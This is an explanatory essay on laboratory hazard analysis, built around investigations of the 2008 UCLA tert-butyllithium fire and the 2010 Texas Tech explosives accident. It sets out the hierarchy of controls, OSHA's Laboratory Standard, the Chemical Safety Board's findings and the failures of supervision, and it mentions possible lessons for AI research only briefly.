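# Hazard analysis before experiments: academic chemistry after the UCLA and Texas Tech accidents, and what AI research could take from it

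## Hazards, risks and controls in a research laboratory

Hazard analysis means identifying, before a task begins, what could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm would be, and what to do about it. Chemical companies have done this formally for decades, but American university laboratories had little guidance of their own on how to do it until after two accidents. In December 2008, a fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) killed a research associate. In January 2010, a graduate student lost three fingers in an explosion at Texas Tech University. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the explosion. In *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (October 2011), the CSB asked the American Chemical Society, the main professional body of American chemists, to write guidance that research laboratories could use. The society published *Identifying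 and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories*, a guide to five methods of hazard analysis, in 2015. AI researchers also run experiments whose outcomes nobody can fully predict, so some of what the chemists worked out may be useful to them.

### Hazard, risk and control

The American Chemical Society defines a hazard as a potential for harm that belongs to a substance, a condition or an activity. Corrosive acid, high pressure and scaling up a reaction are all hazards. The Society's task force observes that people find hazardous substances and conditions easier to spot than hazardous activities. That seems right, since a decision to scale up a reaction doesn't come with a warning label the way a bottle of acid does.

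Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be. Of two equally unlikely events, one that could kill carries a higher risk than one that would make somebody ill for a day. The guide's glossary includes both likelihood and severity, but a later chapter defines risk as probability alone. The glossary's definition is more useful because probability alone gives no reason to treat a rare explosion differently from a rare rash. A control is anything that reduces a risk, such as a device, a limit, a procedure or a piece of protective equipment. Hazard analysis is the whole process of identifying hazards, evaluating them and choosing controls.

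The Society's worked example is benzene, a solvent that causes cancer in humans and catches fire easily. These hazards are present in any amount of benzene, wherever it is, and the only way to remove them is to remove the benzene. A chemist can still reduce the risk. Suppose a researcher wears suitable protection and handles small amounts inside a working fume hood, a ventilated cabinet that draws vapour away from the user. The researcher then breathes in and touches little or no benzene, so the likelihood of developing cancer from it is very low.

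The risk of fire depends heavily on how much of a flammable substance is being handled. A few millilitres of benzene hold little fuel, so a fire is unlikely and would probably be small. The American Chemical Society considers it enough to pour the liquid away from heat sources, handle it carefully and keep combustible clutter off the bench. Filling laboratory bottles from a 55-gallon (208-litre) drum involves tens of thousands of times as much benzene. The benzene is no more flammable, but a fire is more likely and would be far more destructive, and the person pouring is also more likely to breathe the vapour. For this job the Society lists stronger ventilation, protection against sparks, electrical grounding, spill protection, skin and respiratory protection, and extra training. The name of the substance is therefore not enough to determine which precautions the work needs.

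The law distinguishes between health hazards, which harm people through exposure, and physical hazards, which include fire, explosion, high pressure and extreme cold. Benzene is both, because it can cause cancer and catch fire.

### Why protective equipment comes last

Safety specialists consider controls in a fixed order, the hierarchy of controls, because some work whether or not anyone is paying attention and others depend on a person doing the right thing every time. The American Chemical Society gives the hierarchy four levels: elimination, engineering controls, administrative controls (mostly procedures and training) and personal protective equipment. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists five because the agency counts substitution separately from elimination.

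Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for example by redesigning a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the chemical with a safer one, though the CDC warns that the replacement may bring new risks. Toluene, a common substitute for benzene, is not a known carcinogen, but it is flammable. Engineering controls, such as ventilation or barriers, keep the hazard away from the worker. According to the CDC, the most effective ones block the hazard at the source, need very little action from the user and are hard to tamper with. Administrative controls change how people work, for example through training or limits on who may enter a room. The last level is personal protective equipment, such as gloves, safety glasses and respirators.

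Protective equipment is at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls because it leaves the hazard in place and relies on the individual. As the CSB points out, the worker must decide which equipment suits the task and then put it on. They must do this every time, whereas a working fume hood keeps drawing vapour away even when a student is tired and inattentive. Protective equipment also acts late. Goggles may save an eye in an explosion, but they don't make the explosion less likely. The CDC still tells employers to provide protective equipment wherever other controls fall short, and while they are putting those controls in place.

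The hierarchy is also a reason to consider hazards early. The CDC notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. A chemist who considers hazards only once the reagents are on the bench is mostly limited to procedures and protective equipment such as goggles.

Researchers cannot always use the highest levels of the hierarchy of controls, because the dangerous substance is sometimes what they are studying. A chemist who studies explosives, for example, cannot eliminate them. Making smaller amounts helps a great deal, but a limit on quantity is an administrative control, and it works only if everyone in the laboratory knows the limit and keeps to it.

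### Who is responsible for what

A university laboratory usually belongs to one research group under a principal investigator (PI), typically a professor, who runs the group and is responsible for its work. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and staff carry out most of the experiments. The American Chemical Society gives the PI the central role in hazard analysis. The PI should examine proposed work for hazards, choose the controls together with the people who will do the work, and review procedures regularly to catch changes. A PI may delegate daily safety duties to a laboratory manager but remains accountable for them. Students and staff should ask questions until they understand the hazards, keep to the agreed controls, speak up when the work changes, and challenge colleagues who ignore the controls.

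The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a handbook on the safe handling of chemicals, instead places the primary responsibility for evaluating hazards on the person performing the experiment. The supervisor shares that responsibility and should check and authorise the evaluation. The two schemes are compatible in principle, but the difference matters when a student does not know enough to see that an experiment needs evaluating, because the supervisor may then have nothing to check.

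The department chair and the university's administrators rank above the PI. The American Chemical Society wants administrators to decide how much risk the institution will tolerate, and each department to decide who can authorise an experiment and when it needs authorising again. The safety office (the university's environmental health and safety staff) inspects laboratories, trains people and advises on controls.

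In practice, power tends to lie with the PIs. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) describes research groups as "fiefdoms", in which PIs run their own affairs as long as they don't interfere with one another, and some regard inspections by outsiders as a violation of academic freedom. The chair who is supposed to oversee them may also be a PI, and the two roles can conflict. The safety office at Texas Tech had no authority to close a laboratory, and the CSB found that the office's staff thought of themselves as consultants.

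Giving the safety office more authority would not have solved everything, because its staff are unlikely to understand the particular hazards of every research project on a campus, and the people best placed to recognise an unusual hazard often want the experiment to go ahead. The CSB acknowledges the limits of safety staff's knowledge and for that reason saw value in audits by researchers with similar backgrounds.

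### What the law requires

The main federal rule for laboratories is *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990), usually called the Laboratory Standard. It comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces workplace safety rules in the United States. Before 1990, OSHA controlled hazardous chemicals through detailed standards for particular substances and, where none existed, through permissible exposure limits, which cap workers' exposure to a substance. That approach suited factories, where people handle large quantities of a chemical in the same process day after day, but laboratory workers use small amounts of many chemicals and often change both the chemicals and the procedures. According to the CSB, the American Chemical Society was instrumental in establishing that laboratories therefore needed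 separate rules.

OSHA's solution was to keep the exposure limits and let each employer decide how to meet them. The employer does so by writing a chemical hygiene plan and carrying it out. The rule took effect on 1 May 1990, and employers had until 31 January 1991 to complete a plan and start following it.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contains the rule's text. It applies to work with hazardous chemicals in containers that one person can easily and safely handle, where the work involves several chemicals or procedures and is not part of production. Making a chemical for sale falls outside it even when the quantities are small, as OSHA explains in a fact sheet. The written plan must include the following:

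- standard operating procedures, which are written steps for doing a task safely, for work with hazardous chemicals;
- criteria for choosing controls, and measures to make sure that fume hoods and other protective equipment work properly;
- training for employees, and access to medical consultation and examinations;
- the circumstances in which an operation needs approval before it starts;
- the people responsible for the plan, among them a chemical hygiene officer who gives technical guidance;
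- extra protection for work with carcinogens, reproductive toxins and highly poisonous substances.

The employer must also review the plan at least once a year.

The item on prior approval comes closest to a hazard review of a particular experiment, but OSHA lets the employer decide which operations need approval, and an employer could name very few. The plan is also required to protect only against health hazards, and the rule mentions fire and explosion only under training. Nor does the rule bind every university. The CSB notes that Texas has no state law extending workplace safety rules to public employees, so a public university there writes its plan voluntarily.

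Even a good plan may be of little help with a particular experiment. Most plans contain only general procedures, according to the National Research Council, and a researcher has to look up the substances elsewhere. Researchers usually start with the safety data sheet, a document of several pages in which the supplier describes a chemical's properties, hazards, handling and first aid. The Council considers these sheets the best single source, but gives several reasons why laboratory workers lose confidence in them. The supplier has to write for the largest scale at which anyone might use the chemical, so most sheets prescribe breathing apparatus, heavy rubber gloves and boots for cleaning up a spill, even for acetone, a common solvent of low toxicity. Many also list every conceivable health effect without marking the serious ones. Someone who has read a few dozen of these sheets might skip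 one that contains an important warning.

### What industry did, and what the Chemical Safety Board could do

Chemical companies had gone further than data sheets and general plans. By 2011, according to the CSB, they had spent more than 30 years using hazard evaluations, which are organised efforts to find and analyse what could go wrong in a process. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, which writes guidelines for the industry, had published a 550-page book that covers 12 evaluation methods with worked examples.

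Universities could not adopt the book unchanged. A chemical plant often makes a limited number of products within well-defined operating limits, while two students under the same PI may be working on projects with quite different hazards. The Center's own recommendations reflect this difference. Of the seven methods in one chart, it recommends five for routine plant operation but only three for research and development. An academic laboratory could still use industrial methods. The CSB cites a 2009 paper by Zakzeski about one where researchers learned a standard industrial method and audited their own work. But the agency found no comprehensive guidance on hazard evaluation written for research laboratories, so it asked the chemists' society to develop some.

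Congress created the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and the agency began work in January 1998. According to the CSB's account of its origins, Congress modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and kept it separate from the agencies that write and enforce the rules. Its investigators interview witnesses, examine records, send samples for testing and look for the causes of an accident, which generally takes six to eighteen months. The CSB does not issue fines or citations. It can only make recommendations to companies, regulators, trade associations, unions and others, and its staff track whether the recipients carry them out.

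The reason for this weakness is that an investigator with no rules of its own to defend is free to conclude that a regulator's rules were inadequate, as the CSB did when it criticised the reach of OSHA's Laboratory Standard. But the CSB's influence then depends on whether recipients are willing to act, and on the agency's survival, which is not assured. Congress voted it $14 million in January 2026, to last until 30 September, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The President proposed zero for the following year, according to the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. The American Chemical Society accepted the recommendation addressed to it and wrote a guide, but the Society does not set binding standards either, so no university had to use it.

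## The UCLA fire: a known danger that nobody reviewed

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at UCLA, spilled tert-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites on contact with air. It set fire to her clothes, and she died of her burns 18 days later. The supplier warned on the label that the chemical catches fire spontaneously, and had published a bulletin on how to transfer such liquids safely. There is no evidence that anyone in the laboratory went through that bulletin with her.

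Sangji was an employee, not a graduate student, so the case fell to Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency. The CSB did not investigate it. Cal/OSHA investigated the fire twice, first to decide whether UCLA had broken safety rules and then whether anyone had committed a crime. The fullest account comes from the second investigation, Baudendistel's *Investigation Report* (2009). Brian Baudendistel, a senior investigator at the agency, lists involuntary manslaughter among the possible charges, so he is arguing a case. But he also quotes at length from his interviews, many of them under oath, so readers can check his conclusions against them.

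### The experiment and the fire

Sangji had graduated in chemistry in May 2008 and joined Patrick Harran's group on 13 October. Harran, the PI, had arrived only in July, and his group was working in crowded temporary laboratories until its permanent ones were ready. He estimated that Sangji spent two-thirds of her time setting up instruments and one-third on chemistry.

On 17 October, in her first week, Sangji ran a reaction that begins by combining vinyl bromide with tert-butyllithium. *Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009), an article based on her notebook and on official records, reports that E. J. Corey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, considered this route acceptable. She used 3.0 ml of vinyl bromide and 53.79 ml of tert-butyllithium solution. In December she wanted three times as much product, so she planned to use 9.0 ml and 159.5 ml. The second volume was slightly less than triple because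 she had measured the concentration of the new tert-butyllithium solution twice and found it slightly stronger than the old one. Nobody checked the transfer of the solution as carefully as she had checked the chemistry.

The solution came in 100 ml bottles and her plastic syringe held 60 ml, so she divided the 159.5 ml into three draws of about 53 ml each. Harran talked to her that morning and knew she was going to scale up the reaction, though he said he didn't know by how much. He then worked in his office on the floor above. The university was on winter break. Two postdoctoral researchers were in or near the laboratory, but neither was supervising her. Her fume hood was so full of apparatus that she had to work near its front edge.

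During one of the draws, the plunger came out of the syringe. The liquid spilled onto Sangji's hands and torso and ignited. She was wearing nitrile gloves and a synthetic sweatshirt, but no lab coat. The laboratory had a safety shower, but she ran the other way, towards the exit. Weifeng Chen, a postdoctoral researcher, wrapped his lab coat around her, and when the coat caught fire he poured water on her from a sink. His colleague Hui Ding called 911, and the campus police logged the call at 2:54 p.m. Sangji had second- and third-degree burns over about 43% of her body.

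Sangji told fire investigators in the emergency room that she had pulled the plunger out too far. Kemsley lists other possible contributing causes. Sangji may have forgotten to turn on the nitrogen supply to the bottle and been pulling against a partial vacuum, or air or moisture may have made the plunger stick. Both are compatible with her account, because people pull harder on a plunger that resists. An early Cal/OSHA report gave the amount in the syringe as 20 ml, but her statement fits a nearly full syringe much better.

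The records also conflict on hexane, a flammable solvent that was not part of the experiment. Sangji said that hexane had spilled on her clothes and caught fire, and Kemsley describes an open flask of it in the hood, which Sangji knocked over. Baudendistel reports that there was no open container of hexane in or around the hood. Harran said he knew nothing about any hexane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*. The missing container proves little, because the fire marshal took his photographs only after Harran had cleaned up flasks and other glassware while making the experiment safe at fire officials' request. Harran also had Chen and Ding remove drums of solvent from the room before a locksmith secured it. He said that the drums had nothing to do with the accident but looked bad, and UCLA's police concluded that nobody had committed a crime. Hexane would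 have made the fire worse, but it isn't needed to explain the fire, since the tert-butyllithium was dissolved in pentane, which is also extremely flammable.

### Departures from bulletin AL-134

The supplier, Aldrich, gives instructions in Technical Bulletin AL-134. The March 1997 edition describes how to transfer a liquid that must not touch air, using either a syringe or a cannula, which is a tube with a needle at each end. Nitrogen pressure pushes the liquid through the cannula from the bottle into another closed vessel. A cannula has no plunger to pull out, and Aldrich recommends it for 50 ml or more. Each of Sangji's draws exceeded that amount, and the whole transfer was more than 150 ml. Harran told Cal/OSHA that a cannula would have prevented the accident.

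The bulletin is somewhat unclear on this point. Another passage describes syringe transfers of up to 100 ml as easy, so a chemist who had read the bulletin could still have chosen a syringe. But Sangji's transfer departed from the bulletin or from usual practice in several other ways.

Sangji's syringe was too small. Chemists who handle pyrophoric liquids, which ignite in air, follow a "two times" rule: the syringe should hold at least twice the amount they intend to draw. Sangji drew 53 ml at a time, which required a syringe of at least 106 ml. She used a 60 ml syringe, which should take no more than 30 ml, so following the rule would have meant six draws instead of three. When a syringe is almost 90% full, as hers was, the plunger is so far out of the barrel that it becomes unstable, and a slight overshoot can pull it free. A raised ring inside the barrel was meant to stop the plunger,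 but the manufacturer's American representative said that it could resist at most 10 pounds of force.

Baudendistel attributes the two-times rule to Aldrich's procedures and the scientific literature, but it appears in neither the 1997 edition of the bulletin nor the 2010 edition, Sigma-Aldrich's *Handling Air-Sensitive Reagents*. Mark Potyen, a chemist at the company, told Baudendistel it was the usual rule of thumb. Ding knew the rule, but Paul Hurley, the postdoctoral researcher who was supposed to have trained Sangji, said he would use a 10 ml syringe to draw 10 ml. Harran conceded that drawing 50 ml into a 60 ml syringe was "pushing it". Some universities now put the rule in writing. Sacramento State (2024), for example, tells researchers never to fill a syringe beyond half its capacity.

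Sangji's needle was too short for her to use it with the bottle clamped upright. Aldrich specifies a needle one to two feet long, which reaches the liquid while the bottle stands upright, and its drawing shows a ring support holding the bottle in place. Sangji's needle was about two inches long (the records range from 1.5 to 2.5). According to Harran, it would not have touched the liquid even in a full bottle, so she had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side. That probably left her one hand to hold a large, nearly full syringe and pull its plunger. Potyen said the job needs both hands on the syringe.

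Aldrich also warns against pulling the plunger. The nitrogen pressure in the bottle should push it back slowly, because pulling causes leaks and gas bubbles. Any air that gets in reacts with the liquid and can leave solid deposits that make the plunger stick. But the recommended pressure, 3 to 5 pounds per square inch, is too weak to move a plastic syringe's plunger, so anyone who chose plastic had to pull. Harran considered pressurising the bottle dangerous because the plunger "can jump on you", and Ding also avoided it unless he had a glass syringe. Sacramento State's guidance permits either pressure or a gentle pull. Competent chemists therefore disagreed about pulling the plunger, and it may have been fairly safe when drawing a small volume from a clamped bottle.

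The same is true of plastic syringes. Potyen argued that the bulletin rules them out because it requires oven-dried equipment, and plastic can't go in a hot oven. But the 2010 edition lists plastic syringes of up to 20 ml among the equipment for these transfers.

Finally, Aldrich advises using a syringe for only one transfer, because residue can react with air or moisture and jam it. Three draws would have called for three syringes. Reuse was common in Harran's laboratory, and Baudendistel thinks Sangji reused hers too. Harran later found a bottle on its side with about a fifth of its contents left. A single draw would have left nearly half, so Sangji may have been on her second draw, but some of the liquid could also have leaked out or burned.

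Anyone who compared Sangji's plan with the bulletin would have caught the short needle, the tipped bottle, the pulled plunger and the reused syringe. They would also have seen that Aldrich recommends a cannula for amounts as large as 53 ml. The only precaution missing from the bulletin was the two-times rule.

It is unclear when these habits began. Ding remembered seeing a cannula in Sangji's hood during an earlier reaction with tert-butyllithium and assumed that she and Hurley had used it. Harran thought that Sangji might have been repeating her October method on a larger scale. If she also used a 60 ml syringe in October, that first draw was as large as those in December, and scaling up meant taking the same risk three times instead of once.

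### Training, procedures and lab coats

Harran first told Cal/OSHA that the laboratory followed AL-134 as its standard operating procedure (SOP) and that senior researchers demonstrated it to newcomers. He later said the group used the bulletin only "in a general way" and that chemists hand down such knowledge, which he called "lore", from one generation to the next. He had never discussed the bulletin or the properties of tert-butyllithium with Sangji, and had assumed that Hurley would show her the transfer.

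Hurley could not remember doing so. On 16 October, the day before her first run, Sangji had emailed him to ask for his protocol, and he thought he had probably printed out a published procedure for her. He may never have read AL-134 himself. He usually didn't clamp the bottle, and he pulled the plunger and reused syringes. Baudendistel noticed that Sangji used many of the same techniques and inferred that Hurley had given her some guidance. If that is right, the problem went beyond a lack of training, because she had learned an unsafe method from a more experienced colleague.

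Hurley also said that a plunger stuck in about one transfer in 20, and that he would then pull a little harder. A few times he had pulled one right out and spilled some of the liquid, though he thought it had probably never been a pyrophoric one. Safety specialists call such events near misses, because they could have caused an injury but did not. Hurley had no written procedure in which to record what he had learned from them, and he left UCLA in November, before Sangji's second run.

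UCLA's safety manual required each laboratory to write standard operating procedures for its hazardous work, setting out the hazards, the steps and the protective equipment. But the safety office did not normally review them, and Michael Wheatley, the officer responsible for the chemistry department, had never reviewed one before the fire. The university did not require PIs to take safety training, and Sangji had received no general safety training from UCLA either. James Gibson, the head of the safety office, told Kemsley that Sangji had started too late for the autumn session and would have been expected at the next one in January. Harran, however, believed that UCLA did not offer the course to people in her job category.

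Wheatley had inspected Harran's laboratories on 30 October and noted that people were not wearing lab coats. PIs usually had 30 days to correct such problems. On 12 November Harran asked to postpone a meeting about the findings until the group moved to its permanent laboratories, and Wheatley agreed. The group moved in early January, after the fire.

Wheatley wrote in his report that researchers must wear lab coats. But Andrew Roberts, the graduate student who accompanied him, said Wheatley had told him coats were optional, and Wheatley agreed that university policy did not strictly require them. Harran said he encouraged people to wear coats and had always seen Sangji in one, but several of her colleagues said she often went without. Baudendistel found no record that UCLA had ever issued her a coat.

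A cotton coat might not have been enough. Harran thought it would be, but Potyen called a fire-resistant coat the bare minimum. The coat that Chen wrapped around Sangji burned. Even the right coat would only have limited her injuries after the spill. Using a cannula, or clamping the bottle and using a long needle, would have made the spill less likely.

Two earlier accidents had given the safety office reason to act. In November 2007, Matthew Graf, a graduate student, knocked over a bottle of ethanol near a lit burner, set his shirt on fire and spent about a week in hospital. On 22 December 2008, a week before Sangji's accident, a reaction vessel exploded in the same building, burning another graduate student, Jonah Chung, and cutting his face and neck. Neither student was wearing a lab coat. In 2000 and again in about 2004, William Peck, who managed laboratory inspections, had identified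 missing protective equipment as one of the most common violations. He told Baudendistel that it was hard to convince professors, and that his office did not enforce the rule. When Baudendistel went to interview Graf in September 2009, he found him working at a laboratory bench without a lab coat.

### How Harran and UCLA defended themselves

Harran and UCLA maintained that Sangji was an experienced chemist who knew the necessary techniques. In a public statement quoted in Berkeley Science Review's *Risky business* (2013), Harran called her death a "tragic accident" and said he had underestimated her understanding of the care such materials need. He considered the criticisms of his laboratory's training and inspections largely unrelated to her death. On her first day, he had watched her carry out a reaction without difficulty over four or five hours, including a transfer under nitrogen. He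 had told her to work with someone experienced before trying anything new and to come to him with questions. He said he hoped no senior member of his group would ever teach anyone to hold a bottle and syringe as she must have done.

Some evidence supports this defence. The president of Norac Pharma, where Sangji had worked that summer, said she had more research experience than most people with a bachelor's degree. Several experienced chemists told Baudendistel that plastic syringes were commonly used for tert-butyllithium, so the practice was not unique to Harran's group.

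But the claims about her experience are poorly supported. Harran told the fire marshals that he thought she had carried out the procedure three times before, but her notebook shows one earlier run. UCLA's spokesperson said that her work history showed familiarity with pyrophoric chemicals, but both her college adviser and Norac's president said that she had not used them. At Norac she had worked under close supervision. The transfer that Harran watched on her first day involved only a small amount of a liquid that does not ignite in air. Baudendistel replied, convincingly, that techniques that are acceptable with a harmless liquid may be deadly with a pyrophoric one. Her success that day was therefore weak evidence that she could handle tert-butyllithium safely.

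### The fine, the charges and the settlements

On 4 May 2009, Cal/OSHA issued four citations to UCLA for failing to train its staff, keep training records, correct unsafe conditions and require suitable clothing. UCLA paid the fines, which totaled $31,875. Baudendistel finished his criminal report that December and concluded that a proper SOP, training and suitable clothing would have prevented Sangji's death. The report remained confidential until January 2012, when the Los Angeles Times (2012) published its findings.

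On 27 December 2011, the Los Angeles County District Attorney filed felony charges against Harran and the Regents, the university's governing body. The Regents faced three counts of causing an employee's death by wilfully violating safety standards on training, correcting unsafe conditions and protective clothing.

The Regents settled with the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office in July 2012. Under the *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, they accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against them. The Regents also promised to endow a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name and to pay up to $50,000 for additional state inspections. The agreement ran for four years and covered the chemistry and biochemistry departments on every campus of the University of California. A serious breach could cost the Regents up to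 another $500,000.

Several of the safety measures in the agreement addressed what had gone wrong in Harran's laboratory. New PIs had to complete safety training before they could run a laboratory. Experienced researchers had to write an SOP for listed chemicals, including tert-butyllithium, that took the manufacturer's recommendations into account. The PI and everyone who used the SOP had to sign it, and the PI had to review and approve it again before anyone worked at a larger scale than it covered. Anyone working with pyrophoric or flammable liquids had to wear a flame-resistant coat. The agreement also prohibited handling pyrophoric liquids alone, though that rule by itself might have changed little in December 2008, since Chen was in the room.

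Harran reached a separate agreement with the prosecutors in June 2014, which put his case on hold while he performed community service and met other conditions. A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018. Neither case went to trial, so no jury decided whether the failures at UCLA were crimes.

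## The Texas Tech explosion and the Chemical Safety Board's findings

The fullest account of the Texas Tech explosion comes from the CSB, which had never before investigated an accident in an academic laboratory. Federal law bars people from using the agency's conclusions in a suit for damages, whereas the fullest account of the UCLA fire comes from an investigator who was building a criminal case. The CSB's case study concentrates on the university and the organisations around it, and names nobody who worked in the laboratory. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) names several of the people who worked there and draws on police and university records, some of which show the injured student much less favourably than the case study does.

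### The experiment and the explosion

In October 2008, Texas Tech joined ALERT, an explosives research programme that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded through Northeastern University. The Texas Tech researchers made new compounds that might one day become a security threat and measured their properties, so that others could work out how to detect them. Brandon Weeks, a chemical engineer, was the lead PI. His co-PI, the chemist Louisa Hope-Weeks, supervised Preston Brown, a fifth-year graduate student. Brown had joined the project about a year before the accident and had not worked with explosives before. He read the literature on similar compounds by himself but received no formal training in handling them. By late 2009 he was training a first-year student to take over from him.

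In December the two students began making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They planned to measure how it behaved when heated and how easily a blow would set it off. The second test involves dropping a hammer on a sample. According to the CSB, each drop uses 15 to 20 milligrams, and a meaningful result takes several drops from different heights. A batch of 100 milligrams would be enough for only five or six drops. The students worried that differences between small batches would distort the results, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, enough for all their tests.

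That was a reasonable argument for a larger batch, but not for 10 grams, which was enough for at least 500 hammer drops. Weeks told the police that there was "no logical reason" to use so much. According to the police report, fully testing a compound usually takes 50 to 100 milligrams. That seems low given how much each hammer drop uses, but even 30 drops would have used only 0.6 grams.

The students thought they could make the compound safe by keeping it wet. In their experience, water or hexane kept small amounts from catching fire or exploding when struck, and they expected larger amounts to behave the same way. Nobody formally evaluated that assumption. Hexane evaporates quickly, and it may not have reached the inside of every lump. The lumps may also have differed from the rest of the product. Keith Butler, the chief chemist at an ammunition manufacturer, told Kemsley that a batch of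 5 or 10 grams might contain impurities that did not appear in 100 milligrams, or a more dangerous crystal form of the same compound. He would have separated the lumps and tested them. Nobody has established which of these explanations, if any, is correct. The students never weighed the product, and they gave conflicting accounts of whether it contained nickel or cobalt. A bomb squad destroyed what remained of it after the explosion.

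On 7 January 2010, Brown saw lumps in the product and wanted uniform particles, so he put about half of it in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps with a pestle. He wore goggles but worked at an open bench, and the laboratory had no blast shields. When he finished, he took off the goggles and walked away. He then came back to stir the compound "one more time" without putting them back on, and it detonated. He lost three fingers of his left hand, and the blast perforated his left eye and burned his hands and face. The other student was not hurt.

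### How the 100-milligram limit got lost

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011), the two PIs believed they had set a limit of 100 milligrams, about a fiftieth of what was in the mortar. They had told some students about the limit in person and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. But none of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should work with "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. The laboratory had no written procedure for making explosives and no written limit on quantities.

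Kemsley reports that Hope-Weeks had told the two students to make no more than 100 milligrams, so the accounts conflict. Hope-Weeks told the university's investigators that she assumed they were keeping to the amounts she had given them, and that she never checked. Miscommunication about the limit cannot be the whole explanation, because 10 grams was more than 30 times the limit even as the students understood it. They probably thought that the hexane made it unnecessary to limit the quantity as usual.

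No rule required the students to ask a PI before scaling up. The CSB found that supervision depended on students seeking advice when they needed it, and a student who doesn't recognise a danger has no reason to ask about it. The PIs could also have learned about the work through weekly group meetings and lab notebooks, but the meetings dealt mainly with results and the PIs did not consistently review the notebooks. Brown's notebook has 14 pages for the four months before the accident, and the only apparent record of a 10-gram synthesis is a short undated entry.

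Anyone who read the supplier's bulletin could have seen most of what was wrong with Sangji's transfer at UCLA, but the Texas Tech students had no such document for their compound. The PIs knew that quantities had to stay small, but nobody in the laboratory had worked out whether a solvent would keep several grams of the compound from exploding under the pressure of a pestle.

### The Swiss cheese model and the six findings

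The CSB based its analysis on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese model", in which each slice is a layer of defence against accidents and the holes are its weaknesses. If a mistake passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice usually stops it. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In the CSB's version, the slices are the researcher, the PI's laboratory, the department, the university, research funders, and finally regulators and professional associations.

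The agency made six findings. Three of them concern Texas Tech:

- The university did not effectively assess and control the physical hazards of research on explosives.
- It did not always record earlier accidents or share the lessons from them.
- The PIs, the department and the administration did not oversee safety adequately.

The others concern organisations outside the university:

- OSHA wrote the Laboratory Standard, which Texas Tech used as its model, to deal with health hazards.
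- Nobody had written comprehensive guidance on hazard evaluation for research laboratories.
- DHS set no safety terms specific to the work it was paying for.

The model helps explain how one last stir could do so much damage, but it treats all the holes alike. The CSB acknowledges in a footnote that it has not considered how much each hole mattered or how reliable each layer was. Some holes at Texas Tech probably mattered far more than others. Most of the chemistry graduate students had never taken general safety training, but the CSB thinks it would probably not have prevented the explosion. A rule that students must ask a PI before scaling up might well have prevented it, because both PIs thought even a gram was far too much.

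### A safety plan written for toxic chemicals

Texas Tech had voluntarily adopted a chemical hygiene plan in 1997. The plan closely followed OSHA's standard and, like it, did not adequately cover physical hazards. It required written procedures for work with carcinogens and with substances that damage genes or harm embryos, but not for work with explosives. Its rules on approving experiments in advance also left out physical hazards. A separate university procedure for explosives covered only training people to handle them and recording how much they used.

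When OSHA wrote the standard, it recognised that the required plans would not cover every laboratory hazard. It expected training and other safety rules to cover the rest. At Texas Tech, the chemistry department had not documented attendance at safety training since 2002. Most of its graduate students had received only the instruction for teaching assistants, a 1991 video made for undergraduates. Undergraduates usually follow a procedure written by someone who has already thought about safety, so a student can begin research without ever having had to look for a hazard.

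The plan made PIs responsible for determining the hazards of any chemical created in their laboratories. But nobody trained them to do it, told them what to include or checked whether they had done it, and the two PIs had not read the whole plan. The university's internal investigation listed the missing hazard determination among the PIs' violations, according to Kemsley. The CSB, however, read the plan as requiring a hazard determination only for health hazards. Since even investigators disagreed about what the plan required, a busy professor could easily have misunderstood it before the accident.

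The problem probably extended well beyond Texas Tech. About half of the 120 university accidents in the CSB's database had happened at public universities in states under federal OSHA, where the Laboratory Standard is not binding, though many of those universities used it as a model. The 2011 edition of the National Research Council's handbook includes a short guide to explosive and reactive hazards, but the CSB found that the handbook neither recommends methods for evaluating them nor explains how to tell when an experiment needs the attention of someone more experienced.

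### Two near misses

The same research groups had two near misses about three years before the explosion. In one, a student's reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, which made the banging worse, and the first student fled. People left the building, and the fire department came. The groups concluded that a student should stay nearby because emergency responders may need information, but that advice helps only after something has gone wrong. The CSB thought the groups should also have asked why nobody had evaluated the reaction beforehand, and why the student had turned to another student instead of a principal investigator.

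In the other near miss, a student confused units and made 30 grams of a known explosive, three times as much as Brown and his colleague later made. The group learned of the mistake only when the student described the synthesis at a meeting and the PI asked how much there was. The PI immediately divided the material into smaller, less dangerous amounts, but nobody reported the incident outside the research groups. Some students who joined the groups later did not hear about either near miss until after the 2010 explosion.

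The CSB believes that written procedures based on the second incident might have made the explosion less likely. But Brown was at that meeting and saw how the PI reacted, so he at least had reason to think that quantity mattered. He had also seen 30 grams of an explosive do no harm. In presenting its findings, the CSB asks whether that was luck or a safeguard working. The question is useful because a near miss can reassure people as easily as it can warn them, but nobody at Texas Tech seems to have asked it at the time.

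### What the funder required

DHS's funding contracts required committees to approve research protocols involving human subjects, laboratory animals or recombinant DNA before the work began. For explosives, they had only a general clause making the university responsible for its researchers' safety. The CSB points out that federal law, which the contracts cited, prescribes conditions for research on people and animals. There was no comparable law to prompt a review for explosives.

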